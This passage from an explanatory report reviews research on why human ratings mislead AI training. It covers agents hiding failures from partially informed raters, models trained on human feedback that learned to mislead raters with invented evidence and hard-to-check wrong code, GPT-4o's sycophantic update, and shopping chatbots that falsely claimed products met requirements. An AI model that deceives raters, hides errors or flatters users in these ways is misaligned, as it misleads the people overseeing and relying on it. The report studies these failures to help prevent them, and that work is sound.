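The algorithm that modelled the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. But Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes, the CUDA case, to luck, because the ambiguity remained and the algorithm happened to settle on harmless values. The other two successes, both NumPy cases, follow from the theory. The algorithm also received the rater's exact choice probabilities and exact beliefs, which no developer has.

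Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, so approximate beliefs might be good enough in those cases. If ambiguity remains, some goals that fit the ratings can lead to even worse behaviour than ignoring the raters' partial view would.

### Beliefs about features

The bigger practical obstacle is that the table of beliefs needs a probability for every possible history of the computer after every possible log, and no rater thinks in such terms. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces complete histories with features, general properties of a run that the rater cares about. Each feature has a true strength in a given run, and the rater forms a belief about that strength from the observations. The rater's score is the sum of the believed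 strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater values that feature.

Suppose the operations manager cares about two things: whether the records arrived and whether a component failed. After a clean log, she is sure that the records arrived and gives a 10% chance to a failed component, and she scores the run at 8.5. After another log, which shows that the records arrived but a component failed, she scores the run at −5. If the algorithm knows what she believed both times, it has two equations:

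records + 0.1 × failure = 8.5

records + 1 × failure = −5

Solving the equations shows that she values the records at 10 and a failed component at −15. The algorithm can now score the run with the hidden failure at −5, although she rated it 8.5. If she had seen only clean logs, the algorithm would have had one equation with two unknowns.

Lang and Forré call a model of the rater's beliefs complete when nothing remains ambiguous in this way. A model is guaranteed to be complete if the true features of every possible run can be written as a weighted combination of feature lists that the rater believed at some point. The rater can be wrong about particular runs, as long as the algorithm is given the rater's beliefs and those beliefs are varied enough.

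Their framework also covers raters who see the full record but can't judge it. A rater may read every line of a false mathematical proof and still believe it is correct. The same formulas apply, because they depend on the difference between the features the run has and those the rater believes it has. The manager's unread 30,000-line log fits this description too.

The algorithm still needs a model of the rater's beliefs, and nobody has even a complete list of the features a person cares about. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model can be enough if a linear map can translate its features into the rater's in a way that agrees with the rater's beliefs about the observations. They suggest building this model from the internal representations of a large AI model, assuming these already contain most of the concepts people use. They don't test the proposal with experiments, and it would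 make the correction depend on how well the AI model represents what people believe.

### What the theory depends on

The most important assumption is that the rater does not know the agent's policy. Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater knew it, understood the environment and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J, so training would have no difference between them to exploit. For example, a rater who knows that the agent always hides CUDA errors also knows that a log with no CUDA message can only come from a hidden failure, and scores it at −5 when r = 1. If success and failure are equally likely, the rater then values the policy at 3 points, its true value. Such a rater could give correct feedback without seeing any runs, by calculating the policy's average return.

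No real rater is in this position, but the proof shows that hiding failures improves the agent's ratings only while the rater's beliefs lag behind the agent's behaviour. Training tends to create that lag, because it changes the agent after the raters have formed their beliefs about it. Collecting fresh ratings helps only if the raters have found out about the hidden failures in the meantime. In Dandekar and colleagues' driving study, people rated risky driving somewhat more cautiously, but only after they were shown a video of a crash.

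The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and a training process that finds the highest-scoring policy. Real training is less thorough. For example, an agent that never discards an error message during training is not rewarded for doing so. The theory therefore predicts the direction in which ratings push an agent, but not how far it will go.

Two other simplifications probably make the theory optimistic. It assumes that raters average over everything that might have happened, and Lang and colleagues expect real judgement to cause problems at least as bad. It also assumes that what raters see depends only on the state of the environment, which leaves out agents that tell the rater how the job went. As the previous section showed, raters sometimes accept such accounts without checking them.

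*RLHS* (2025) points out that a rater can also go wrong by mispredicting the consequences that come after the run. A later section covers this separate problem.

### Does this happen with real people?

Lang and colleagues used only simulated raters, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge the output of two language models before and after training. Both models had about seven billion parameters and are far less capable than today's best models.

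In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 raters, hired online, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. They had the whole passage but time to read only about a fifth of it, since passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read at the pace assumed earlier. In the other task, the model wrote a short program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could write and run tests. Raters earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether they were judging a model from before or after training.

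Wen and colleagues trained their models with proxies for people's verdicts instead of using the verdicts directly. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, people had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and this reward agreed with their verdicts nearly as well as people agreed with each other.

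| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Raters' error rate before and after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

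Approval rose in all three experiments, although the models' answers became barely more accurate. In the first, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They did not seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

This closely matches deceptive inflation. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one 0, accepting a wrong answer is an overestimation error of 1. After training, raters made that error more often and the models looked better to them. (The comparison here is with the untrained model, not with the best possible one.)

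The trained models also made their mistakes harder to find. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote, whereas incorrect programs from the untrained model typically failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, they improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

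In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this shows about ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the reading task, the reward models scored arguments without access to the passage, so they could not identify the correct answer. The language model received only the opening of each passage, which in almost nine in ten cases did not contain enough information to answer the question.

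The theory only partly fits the case of missing passages. A reward model that can't see the passage has an extreme form of partial view, so much of the theory's prediction should still apply. But the theory assumes that the agent sees everything and could do the job properly. A model that can't find the answer can gain little by trying to be right, so it can only improve by becoming more persuasive.

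Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to over 70% during training, while the original model's had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the reasoning may have removed some of the original effect.

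The original team replied that they had deliberately limited the reward models' information, because people under time pressure can't check long passages either, and that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power. This is a reasonable defence of limiting the reward models, since the raters had time for only part of each passage. It is less convincing for the language model, because a developer who wants correct answers would normally give the model the text that contains them.

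Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings or rerun the programming experiment, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But the reward did depend on whether the program worked, at least on two easy tests, and nine of the ten students made more errors after the model was trained. The experiment is therefore the least disputed evidence that training on a partial view makes real raters worse at their job (p = 0.049), though it comes from ten students judging short programs.

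## Do ratings given at the end match how things turn out?

In Wen and colleagues' study, raters misjudged answers that were already right or wrong when they read them. The operations manager's rating of the migration is harder to check, because the wrong invoices won't exist until the end of the month. To find out how reliable such ratings are, researchers have to record them and later measure what happened. Few studies of AI systems do this because it takes a long time, and some of the best evidence comes from university teaching.

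### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Scoring a research proposal is a forecast, because nobody has run the experiments yet. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested such forecasts by having people carry out the proposals. In an earlier study, experts had scored ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human researchers and the rest from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The experts didn't know which ideas were which, and the researchers had also evened out the writing style, according to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of this field. The AI's ideas got higher scores.

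For the follow-up, 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out one idea. Twenty-four of the ideas came from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them. They could change details such as the dataset or the sample size, but not the method. They then handed in their code and a short paper. A new group of 58 experts reviewed these on a form much like the earlier one, without knowing where the ideas had come from.

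| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before and after | Change | Human ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8, then 4.7 | −1.0 | 4.9, then 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Excitement | 5.7, then 3.9 | −1.8 | 4.4, then 4.5 | +0.1 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0, then 4.1 | −1.9 | 4.8, then 4.8 | −0.1 |
| Overall | 5.4, then 3.4 | −2.0 | 4.6, then 4.0 | −0.6 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas started ahead and finished behind, but the final difference was not significant when each idea counted once (p between 0.18 and 0.59). It was significant on every measure except novelty when each of the 181 reviews counted separately, but four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about the idea behind it. So the experts had clearly overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, although the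 study doesn't show which group was better.

Different experts scored the proposals and the finished papers, so some of the change could reflect stricter reviewers. That might explain why even the human ideas lost 0.6 points overall. But it can't easily explain why the AI ideas lost 1.3 points more than the human ideas, since the reviewers of the papers didn't know which ideas were the AI's.

Another worry is that the people who carried out the AI ideas happened to do a worse job. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, points out that carrying out an idea tests it more directly, but the result also depends on the researcher's skill. Random assignment should even out most differences in skill, and reviewers found the two groups of projects equally faithful to the original ideas and equally well coded. But people spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours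 compared with 113, and it's not clear whether those ideas needed less work or people put less effort into them.

### What the reviewers of the proposals left out

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' written comments by subject to see what had changed. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work and scored the paper that would result. One wrote about an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict", but still judged it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded.

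Suppose an idea deserves 8 points if its method works and 3 if it doesn't, and the method has a one in four chance of working. A reviewer who weights both outcomes by their probability gives the idea 4.25, while one who assumes the method will work gives it 8. The second reviewer is like someone who rates a clip of a run by valuing its last state as if the rest of the run were certain to go well.

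Once the papers existed, almost every reviewer discussed the measured results. A method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for example, turned out to be little better than a basic prompt asking the model for empathy. The reviewers also raised problems that had hardly come up before:

- comparisons with only the simplest existing methods
- measures that other researchers in the area don't use
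- heavy use of computing power
- doubts about whether the method would work elsewhere

Nobody could have known the results in advance, but a careful reader of the proposal could probably have estimated the computing cost. The reviewers therefore missed some things through inattention, which a checklist might fix.

Reviewers who assumed that ideas would succeed should have given inflated scores to human ideas too, but those scores barely changed, except for the overall score. The most likely explanation is that the AI's proposals more often sounded better than they were. Some also promised more than the budget allowed. Six of the 24 AI ideas planned to have people evaluate the results, and the researchers replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. No human idea needed this change. One reviewer had called one of the six original plans, which involved native speakers of several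 languages, a possible "major contribution". But when Si and colleagues left those six ideas out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, so the switch to automatic scoring accounts for only a small part of the drop.

The early scores also poorly predicted which ideas would do well. Their correlation with the later scores was mostly weak, and among the AI ideas, the proposals rated more exciting tended to become the papers rated less exciting. With only 24 ideas and a few reviews each, much of this could be due to chance, so the drop in the averages is the more reliable finding.

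All the ideas concerned prompting and were small enough to finish within three months, so the result may not carry over to larger projects. A newer model might also propose ideas that hold up better. The scores of the finished papers are also ratings, given by people who know how the experiments went and may judge an idea too harshly if its experiments failed (a later section covers this bias).

Checking forecasts this way is expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, carrying out one idea cost roughly $2,600 in wages, before computing costs, while all the reviews of the resulting paper cost about $210. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* reports that researchers still evaluate ideas before anyone has results, and the expense is probably one reason.

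### Better ratings, worse grades later

University students' grades in more advanced courses show how well their earlier professors prepared them, so researchers can compare students' ratings of those professors with a later outcome that is not itself an opinion. This comparison is normally unreliable because good students may choose good professors, and professors mark differently. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoided both problems by using records from the United States Air Force Academy.

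The academy assigns students to professors at random. Everyone taking introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exams, which the professors mark jointly, so that one professor marks question 1 for all students and another marks question 2. All students, including humanities majors, must then take courses that build on calculus, including a second calculus course and several in engineering. Carrell and West could therefore estimate each introductory calculus professor's effect on students' grades in that course and on the same students' grades in later courses taught by other professors.

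Both effects were real but small, and about the same size. Students whose professor was one standard deviation better than average scored about 0.6% more points in calculus.

Carrell and West report results for six questions from the student evaluations, including how clear the instruction was and how much the student had learned. On all six, professors with higher ratings had students who did better in calculus and worse in later courses. On the question about how much students had learned, professors whose average rating was one point higher had an effect on current grades that was 0.59 standard deviations higher and an effect on later grades that was 0.47 lower. The calculus professor who did least for students' later grades ranked sixth in the evaluations.

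These ratings tracked what students could see at the time, which was how well they were doing in the course. But on these figures, a dean who promoted the highest-rated calculus professors in order to produce better engineers would do slightly worse than one who chose professors at random.

The strength of this reversal is uncertain. For later courses, three of the six results were significant at the usual 5% level and three only at 10%. When professors are ranked, their evaluations have a correlation of 0.36 with their effects on current grades and −0.31 with their effects on later grades. But those rankings use statistically smoothed estimates, and the model's direct estimate of how effects on current and later grades are related implies a correlation of only about −0.15, which could easily be zero. In an earlier version of the work, a 2008 working paper that covered more subjects, Carrell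 and West drew the milder conclusion that student evaluations were "poor predictors" of later achievement.

In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) used random assignment at Bocconi University in Milan and also found that the professors who did most for later grades tended to get worse evaluations. They suggest that students rate how good the experience was for them at the time. In support of this, they found that the evaluations varied with the weather.

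Carrell and West can only speculate about why good current grades went with worse later ones. Every professor saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught mainly what it tested while others taught the subject more broadly. This would fit the finding that professors with over three years' experience raised current grades less and later grades more. Or students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder afterwards to make up for it, in which case their professor deserves no credit for the improvement.

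The evaluations also can't show whether the students were short-sighted or uninformed. In the first year, a future engineer may care a great deal about later courses but not know what they will require. A second evaluation from the same students a year or two later would have helped separate the two explanations. If they had changed their minds about their calculus professors by then, the problem would have been missing information.

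An agent under pressure to make its tests pass is like a professor who has seen the exam. The operations manager sees that the tests pass, but problems they miss may show up in the month-end billing run, just as gaps in students' learning may show up in a later course.

### Approval from users who were misled

Chatbot users usually press thumbs-up or thumbs-down long before they could know whether the AI's advice was any good. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined over 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used AI models to look for three risks:

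- The AI might distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming that neighbours are spying on them.
- It might make moral judgements for the user, such as declaring a partner toxic.
- It might take over personal decisions, such as by writing a break-up message for the user to send word for word.

The models also checked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or writing that they regretted sending a message.

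| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a judgement or taken an action at odds with their own values, often with regret | Well below average |

This is what we would expect if people rate by what they know. Someone who has sent an AI-written message and lost a friend over it has seen the outcome. Users who had sent such messages made remarks like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But someone who now believes in a conspiracy feels well informed. Users in this group had ended relationships and lost money, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

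The lower two rows of the table are weaker evidence than they seem, because the signs used to identify harm also reflect how satisfied the user was. Conversations often counted as harmful actions because the user expressed regret, and users who have just expressed regret are more likely to press thumbs-down. The signs of a false belief included comments like "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. Neither row compares the ratings with an independent measure of what happened afterwards.

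The top row avoids most of this circularity, but it covers only a risk of harm. An AI model judged that risk from the transcript and could not check whether the neighbours really were spying. Its severity ratings fell within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Each thumbs-up applied to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show how the user would have rated a more careful reply. Users chose whether to rate, and someone who regretted the advice a week later would rarely have gone back to change the rating.

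These conversations are also uncommon. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, the most frequent of the three severe risks, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076%. Among rated conversations, the share with at least a moderate risk stayed below 10% throughout the period.

To compare ratings with outcomes properly, researchers have to ask the same people to rate an AI before and after they learn what its advice led to. One shopping experiment, described in the next section, did this.

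### Does the reward model share the users' taste?

If raw approval is higher for risky conversations, a reward model trained on human judgements might learn to favour risky replies. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to get an AI to take over the user's judgement, for example by asking it to settle a moral question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each.

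The researchers then used the reward model to pick the best reply from increasingly large batches. The share of winning replies that take over the user's judgement hardly changed as the batches grew. A larger batch gives the model's scores more influence over which reply wins, so this share would have risen if the model had scored such replies higher than others, or fallen if it had scored them lower.

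This result is better than the users' ratings would suggest, and it implies that a developer need not pass on the full bias in raw approval. But choosing replies with this reward model would leave the problem about as large as before. The AI model that labelled the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, so a modest preference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

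### An update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that had been trained with more weight on users' raw approval. The company withdrew it within days because it had become sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

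The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers such ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Both this test and the automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations tested specifically for sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

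OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday, 24 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would hold back releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

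The evidence doesn't clearly show that users approved at first and suffered later. OpenAI published no figures on how users' ratings changed, and it had measured no long-term consequences when it reversed course three days after the release. It had also released several changes together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

The expert testers knew no more about the consequences than the users did, but they had spent a long time with each new model and judged it against a written description of how it should behave. Some noticed that something was wrong, much as the database specialist might have noticed the time zone setting. But their doubts were vague and mostly about tone and style. They were easy to overrule because nobody had named sycophancy as the problem.

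### Satisfaction with coding agents

Ratings can also pick up things that other measures miss. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from people who used OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, for their own work. Each time the agent finished a piece of work, users saw a prompt in the chat window to rate it from one to five stars. Of more than 36,000 sessions, only 1,747 (about 5%) had a rating, and the average was 4.07 stars.

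The researchers randomly varied which language model ran the agent. They matched each of seven benchmarks to similar tasks from users, and compared the models' differences in benchmark scores with their differences in user satisfaction. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven kinds of task and rated GPT-5 about 8% lower across all tasks. Benchmark scores and ratings differed most on writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark but users rated it 18% lower.

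Chen and colleagues summarise the comparison with correlations across the seven kinds of task. When they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, larger benchmark gains went with larger gains in satisfaction (a correlation of 0.66). For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, they report a weak negative correlation, given as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the seven pairs of differences they list give about +0.3. None of these figures means much, because with only seven points even 0.66 could easily be chance. The disagreements on particular tasks are more informative, though some rest on as few as 35 ratings.

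The disagreement doesn't show that the users were wrong, because a benchmark doesn't measure how their projects turned out. Other evidence suggests that they had reasons for their ratings. In sessions with GPT-5, people sent 32% fewer messages and uploaded code to a shared repository 16% less often, which the researchers take as a sign that they were giving up. Chen and colleagues also read 20 sessions with low ratings and found real problems behind the frustration, such as failed tests and missing software components. On a benchmark, an agent usually gets a complete task and works alone. These users typically sent ten messages in a session, and an agent that works well alone may be poor at this kind of exchange.

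High ratings are harder to interpret. People who upload the agent's code presumably think it is worth keeping, at least for now, yet the correlation between uploading and satisfaction was only 0.12, which accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in ratings. This may be partly because many sessions end before there is anything to upload.

Satisfaction was also hard to predict from the record of a session. The best statistical model used features such as the user's mood and the agent's mistakes, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the actual ratings. Language models that read the full record did worse and gave lower ratings than the users did. OpenAI's o3, for example, rarely gave five stars. The users may have been too generous, or they may have known things about their projects that the record didn't contain. Deciding between these explanations would require checking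 whether the code still worked a few months later, which Chen and colleagues did not do.

### Advice that people rated highly but that changed little

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings of advice with what those people did next. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third decided alone. The lottery was real, and the researchers promised to split the prize as the winner had chosen.

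People rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing and of better quality, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen person from the AI group would give a higher rating than one from the human group about 74% of the time.

The groups differed much less clearly in their donations. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but none of these differences was significant. The amount people planned to give before the chat largely predicted the amount they gave afterwards.

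The ratings probably reflected how the AI behaved in the chats. It wrote about 525 words per chat, compared with 65 from a human adviser, and was more likely to offer facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. It also affirmed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants noticed this and rated the AI as more sycophantic, but it didn't put them off. People who found their adviser more sycophantic also tended to find it less manipulative, whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

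Maier and colleagues think the AI had little effect on donations because it adapted to the people it was advising. When the same model was asked outside a conversation how much to donate, it chose the full £97 all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in the chats, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Advice that stays close to what a person already thinks can sound convincing without changing the person's decision.

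This experiment has no correct answer to compare the ratings with, since nobody can say how much a person ought to give. People may have valued the AI's advice because it informed them or made them more comfortable with their choice, which are reasonable grounds for a good rating. The "convincing" ratings are harder to explain, because the AI's advice did not change donations detectably more than the human advice did. The study also can't rule out that the AI's advice affected donations. The difference between the AI group and the people who decided alone was £4.60, and given the sample size, the true effect could be anything from about £10 less to £1 more.

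## Does it help to show raters the outcome first?

A rating given before the outcome is known is a forecast, and the research ideas and calculus courses in the previous section show how wrong such forecasts can be. Developers could ask for ratings later instead. For example, the operations manager could rate the migration at the end of the month, once the billing program has run. But developers can't wait a month for every rating, and it would be wrong to let people act on bad advice just to collect better feedback.

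In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues simulate what would happen next and show the rater the simulated outcome before asking for a rating. The aim is to give raters the benefit of hindsight without waiting for the real outcome. The paper was first released in 2025 and was published at a computational linguistics conference in 2026.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

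Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three sets to buy. The usefulness of the answer depends on what the customer buys and whether it really has 8K. Liang and colleagues distinguish two estimates of that usefulness:

foresight value = the utility the customer expects, given what they believe after the conversation

hindsight value = the utility that a separate model of the world predicts, given what the customer does

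Utility here is the total reward the customer collects after the conversation, with later rewards counting for less.

An immediate rating reflects foresight value, which a chatbot can raise by helping the customer buy a better television or by making them expect more from the same one. Suppose a set with 8K is worth 1 point and a set without it is worth −1. The customer is considering a cheap set without 8K. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the customer may think there is a 30% chance that the set has 8K, so its foresight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the chatbot claims that the set has 8K, the customer may be 95% sure that it does, which raises the foresight value to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, although the hindsight value of buying the set is −1 in both cases.

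Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the false claim. Hindsight ratings avoid this as long as the conversation affects only which set the customer buys, and not the simulator's prediction of what that set can do. If the simulator is a language model, the developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The simulator may still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't bias them in its favor by misleading the customer.

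How far ahead the rater must see depends on when the consequences arrive. Liang and colleagues consider raters who follow the usual logistic formula and see N steps of what happens after the conversation. The consequences they don't see can change the difference between two returns by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward for one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 points for a rater who sees nothing of what follows, 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A simulation of the migration's first day would leave out the invoices altogether.

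### From a conversation to a training signal

The method has five steps:

1. The customer tells the chatbot what they need and asks about three products. The chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each product, some of them marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. The simulator reveals the outcome, for example that the television lacks 8K.
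4. A rater who has seen the conversation and the outcome compares them with a visit to another shop, and picks the better service.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to behave as it did in the preferred conversations.

For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on ratings given without the third step. Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, played the customer, the rater and the simulator. The chatbots were two smaller models from the same family. Each setting supplied 10,000 training comparisons.

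*RLHS* tests two amounts of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the customer learns only some of the facts, such as whether the product they bought meets their requirement. Real customers are usually in this position. With oracle hindsight, the customer learns everything, including facts about the products they didn't buy.

Partial hindsight penalises false claims about the product people buy, but a chatbot can still mislead them about the alternatives. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers at $950 and $770 had them, and the table didn't specify the racks of a third at $584. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the $584 dishwasher qualified, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended the $950 dishwasher as the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought it and found that the racks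 did adjust, so the outcome didn't reveal that the chatbot had concealed the $770 option.

### What the chatbots learned

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase against the product table. A customer scores 0 for leaving without buying and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price at which the customer could have met the requirement, divided by the price they paid. The customer with the $950 dishwasher scores 770/950, or 0.81.

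The table shows the results for the older of the two chatbots in the shopping task, with partial hindsight. Satisfaction is scored from −1 to 1.

| Training method | What the rater saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a reward model | Conversation and outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Directly on comparisons | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
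| Directly on comparisons | Conversation and outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement. On average, the customers would have been better off buying nothing, which scores 0.

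Hindsight training did better than that, but its average score of 0.18 is still modest. At that average, up to about 40% of purchases could have been unsuitable.

The researchers found the same pattern when a newer chatbot recommended restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied but worsened their results, while training on hindsight ratings improved their results. Training on the shopping task alone also affected scores on unrelated tests. On tests for made-up information, average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

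The simulator didn't need to be especially good. When the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, utility reached 0.12 instead of 0.18 in the version with a reward model. This fits the argument that simulator errors do less harm if the chatbot can't exploit them.

### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature they needed, ask about the price, or decide whether to buy. After deciding, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and all participants rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep the product or return it, which the researchers used to measure regret.

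| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings did not differ meaningfully. After the outcome, the first chatbot's average rating fell by more than a point, while the second's hardly changed. The chatbots differed significantly in later ratings, utility and regret (p < 0.0001 for each).

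Immediate ratings also correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005), but not detectably among those who used the other chatbot (p = 0.47). Both groups came from the same pool and answered the same questions, so the difference is probably due to the chatbots' honesty. If a chatbot admits that none of the televisions has 8K, the customer is disappointed and gives a low rating, and if it truthfully recommends a suitable set, the customer is pleased, so satisfaction varies with the result. A chatbot that always claims to have found a suitable set pleases customers equally whether or not the claim is true.

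*RLHS* reports a "strong correlation" for the hindsight-trained chatbot, which seems too strong a description. If each of its 100 users counted as one data point, the p-value implies a correlation of about 0.34, so immediate ratings accounted for only about 12% of the variation in utility. The contrast still matters in practice because developers might check that ratings match outcomes for one version of a system, then train on those ratings and change the system so that they no longer match.

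### How far this evidence goes

People evaluated the finished chatbots, but a language model produced all the ratings used for training. Liang and colleagues checked this simulated rater against people in a separate study, in which 30 participants judged each of ten scenarios. The model agreed with the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, because a model that agreed with the majority 80% of the time would still match all ten about once in nine attempts.

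Participants in the human study also had little chance to catch a false claim. The chatbot's replies were written in advance, and participants could only choose which of two questions to ask. Real customers might ask "Are you sure?" or look up the television elsewhere. They would also be spending their own money, which might make them more careful before buying and angrier afterwards.

The biggest difference from agent work is how easy the outcome was to find. Each shopping scenario depended on one fact that was already in the product table, and the buyer learned it within minutes. No such table exists for a database migration. To reveal the wrong invoices, somebody would have to know that billing was worth testing, then copy the new system, set its clock to the end of the month and run the billing program. The researchers expect that consequences with several stages will need more elaborate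 simulations.

Keeping the simulation independent is also harder when an agent acts as well as advises. The simulator needs a record of what the agent did, and the easiest source is the agent's closing report. If the simulator relies on that report, a false claim of success can improve the simulated outcome just as it would improve a person's forecast. Running the billing program on the copied system avoids this problem, because the result depends on the data and settings the agent left behind. Even an accurate outcome can distort a rater's view of the decisions that led to it, as the next section explains.

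### Waiting for users to keep the work

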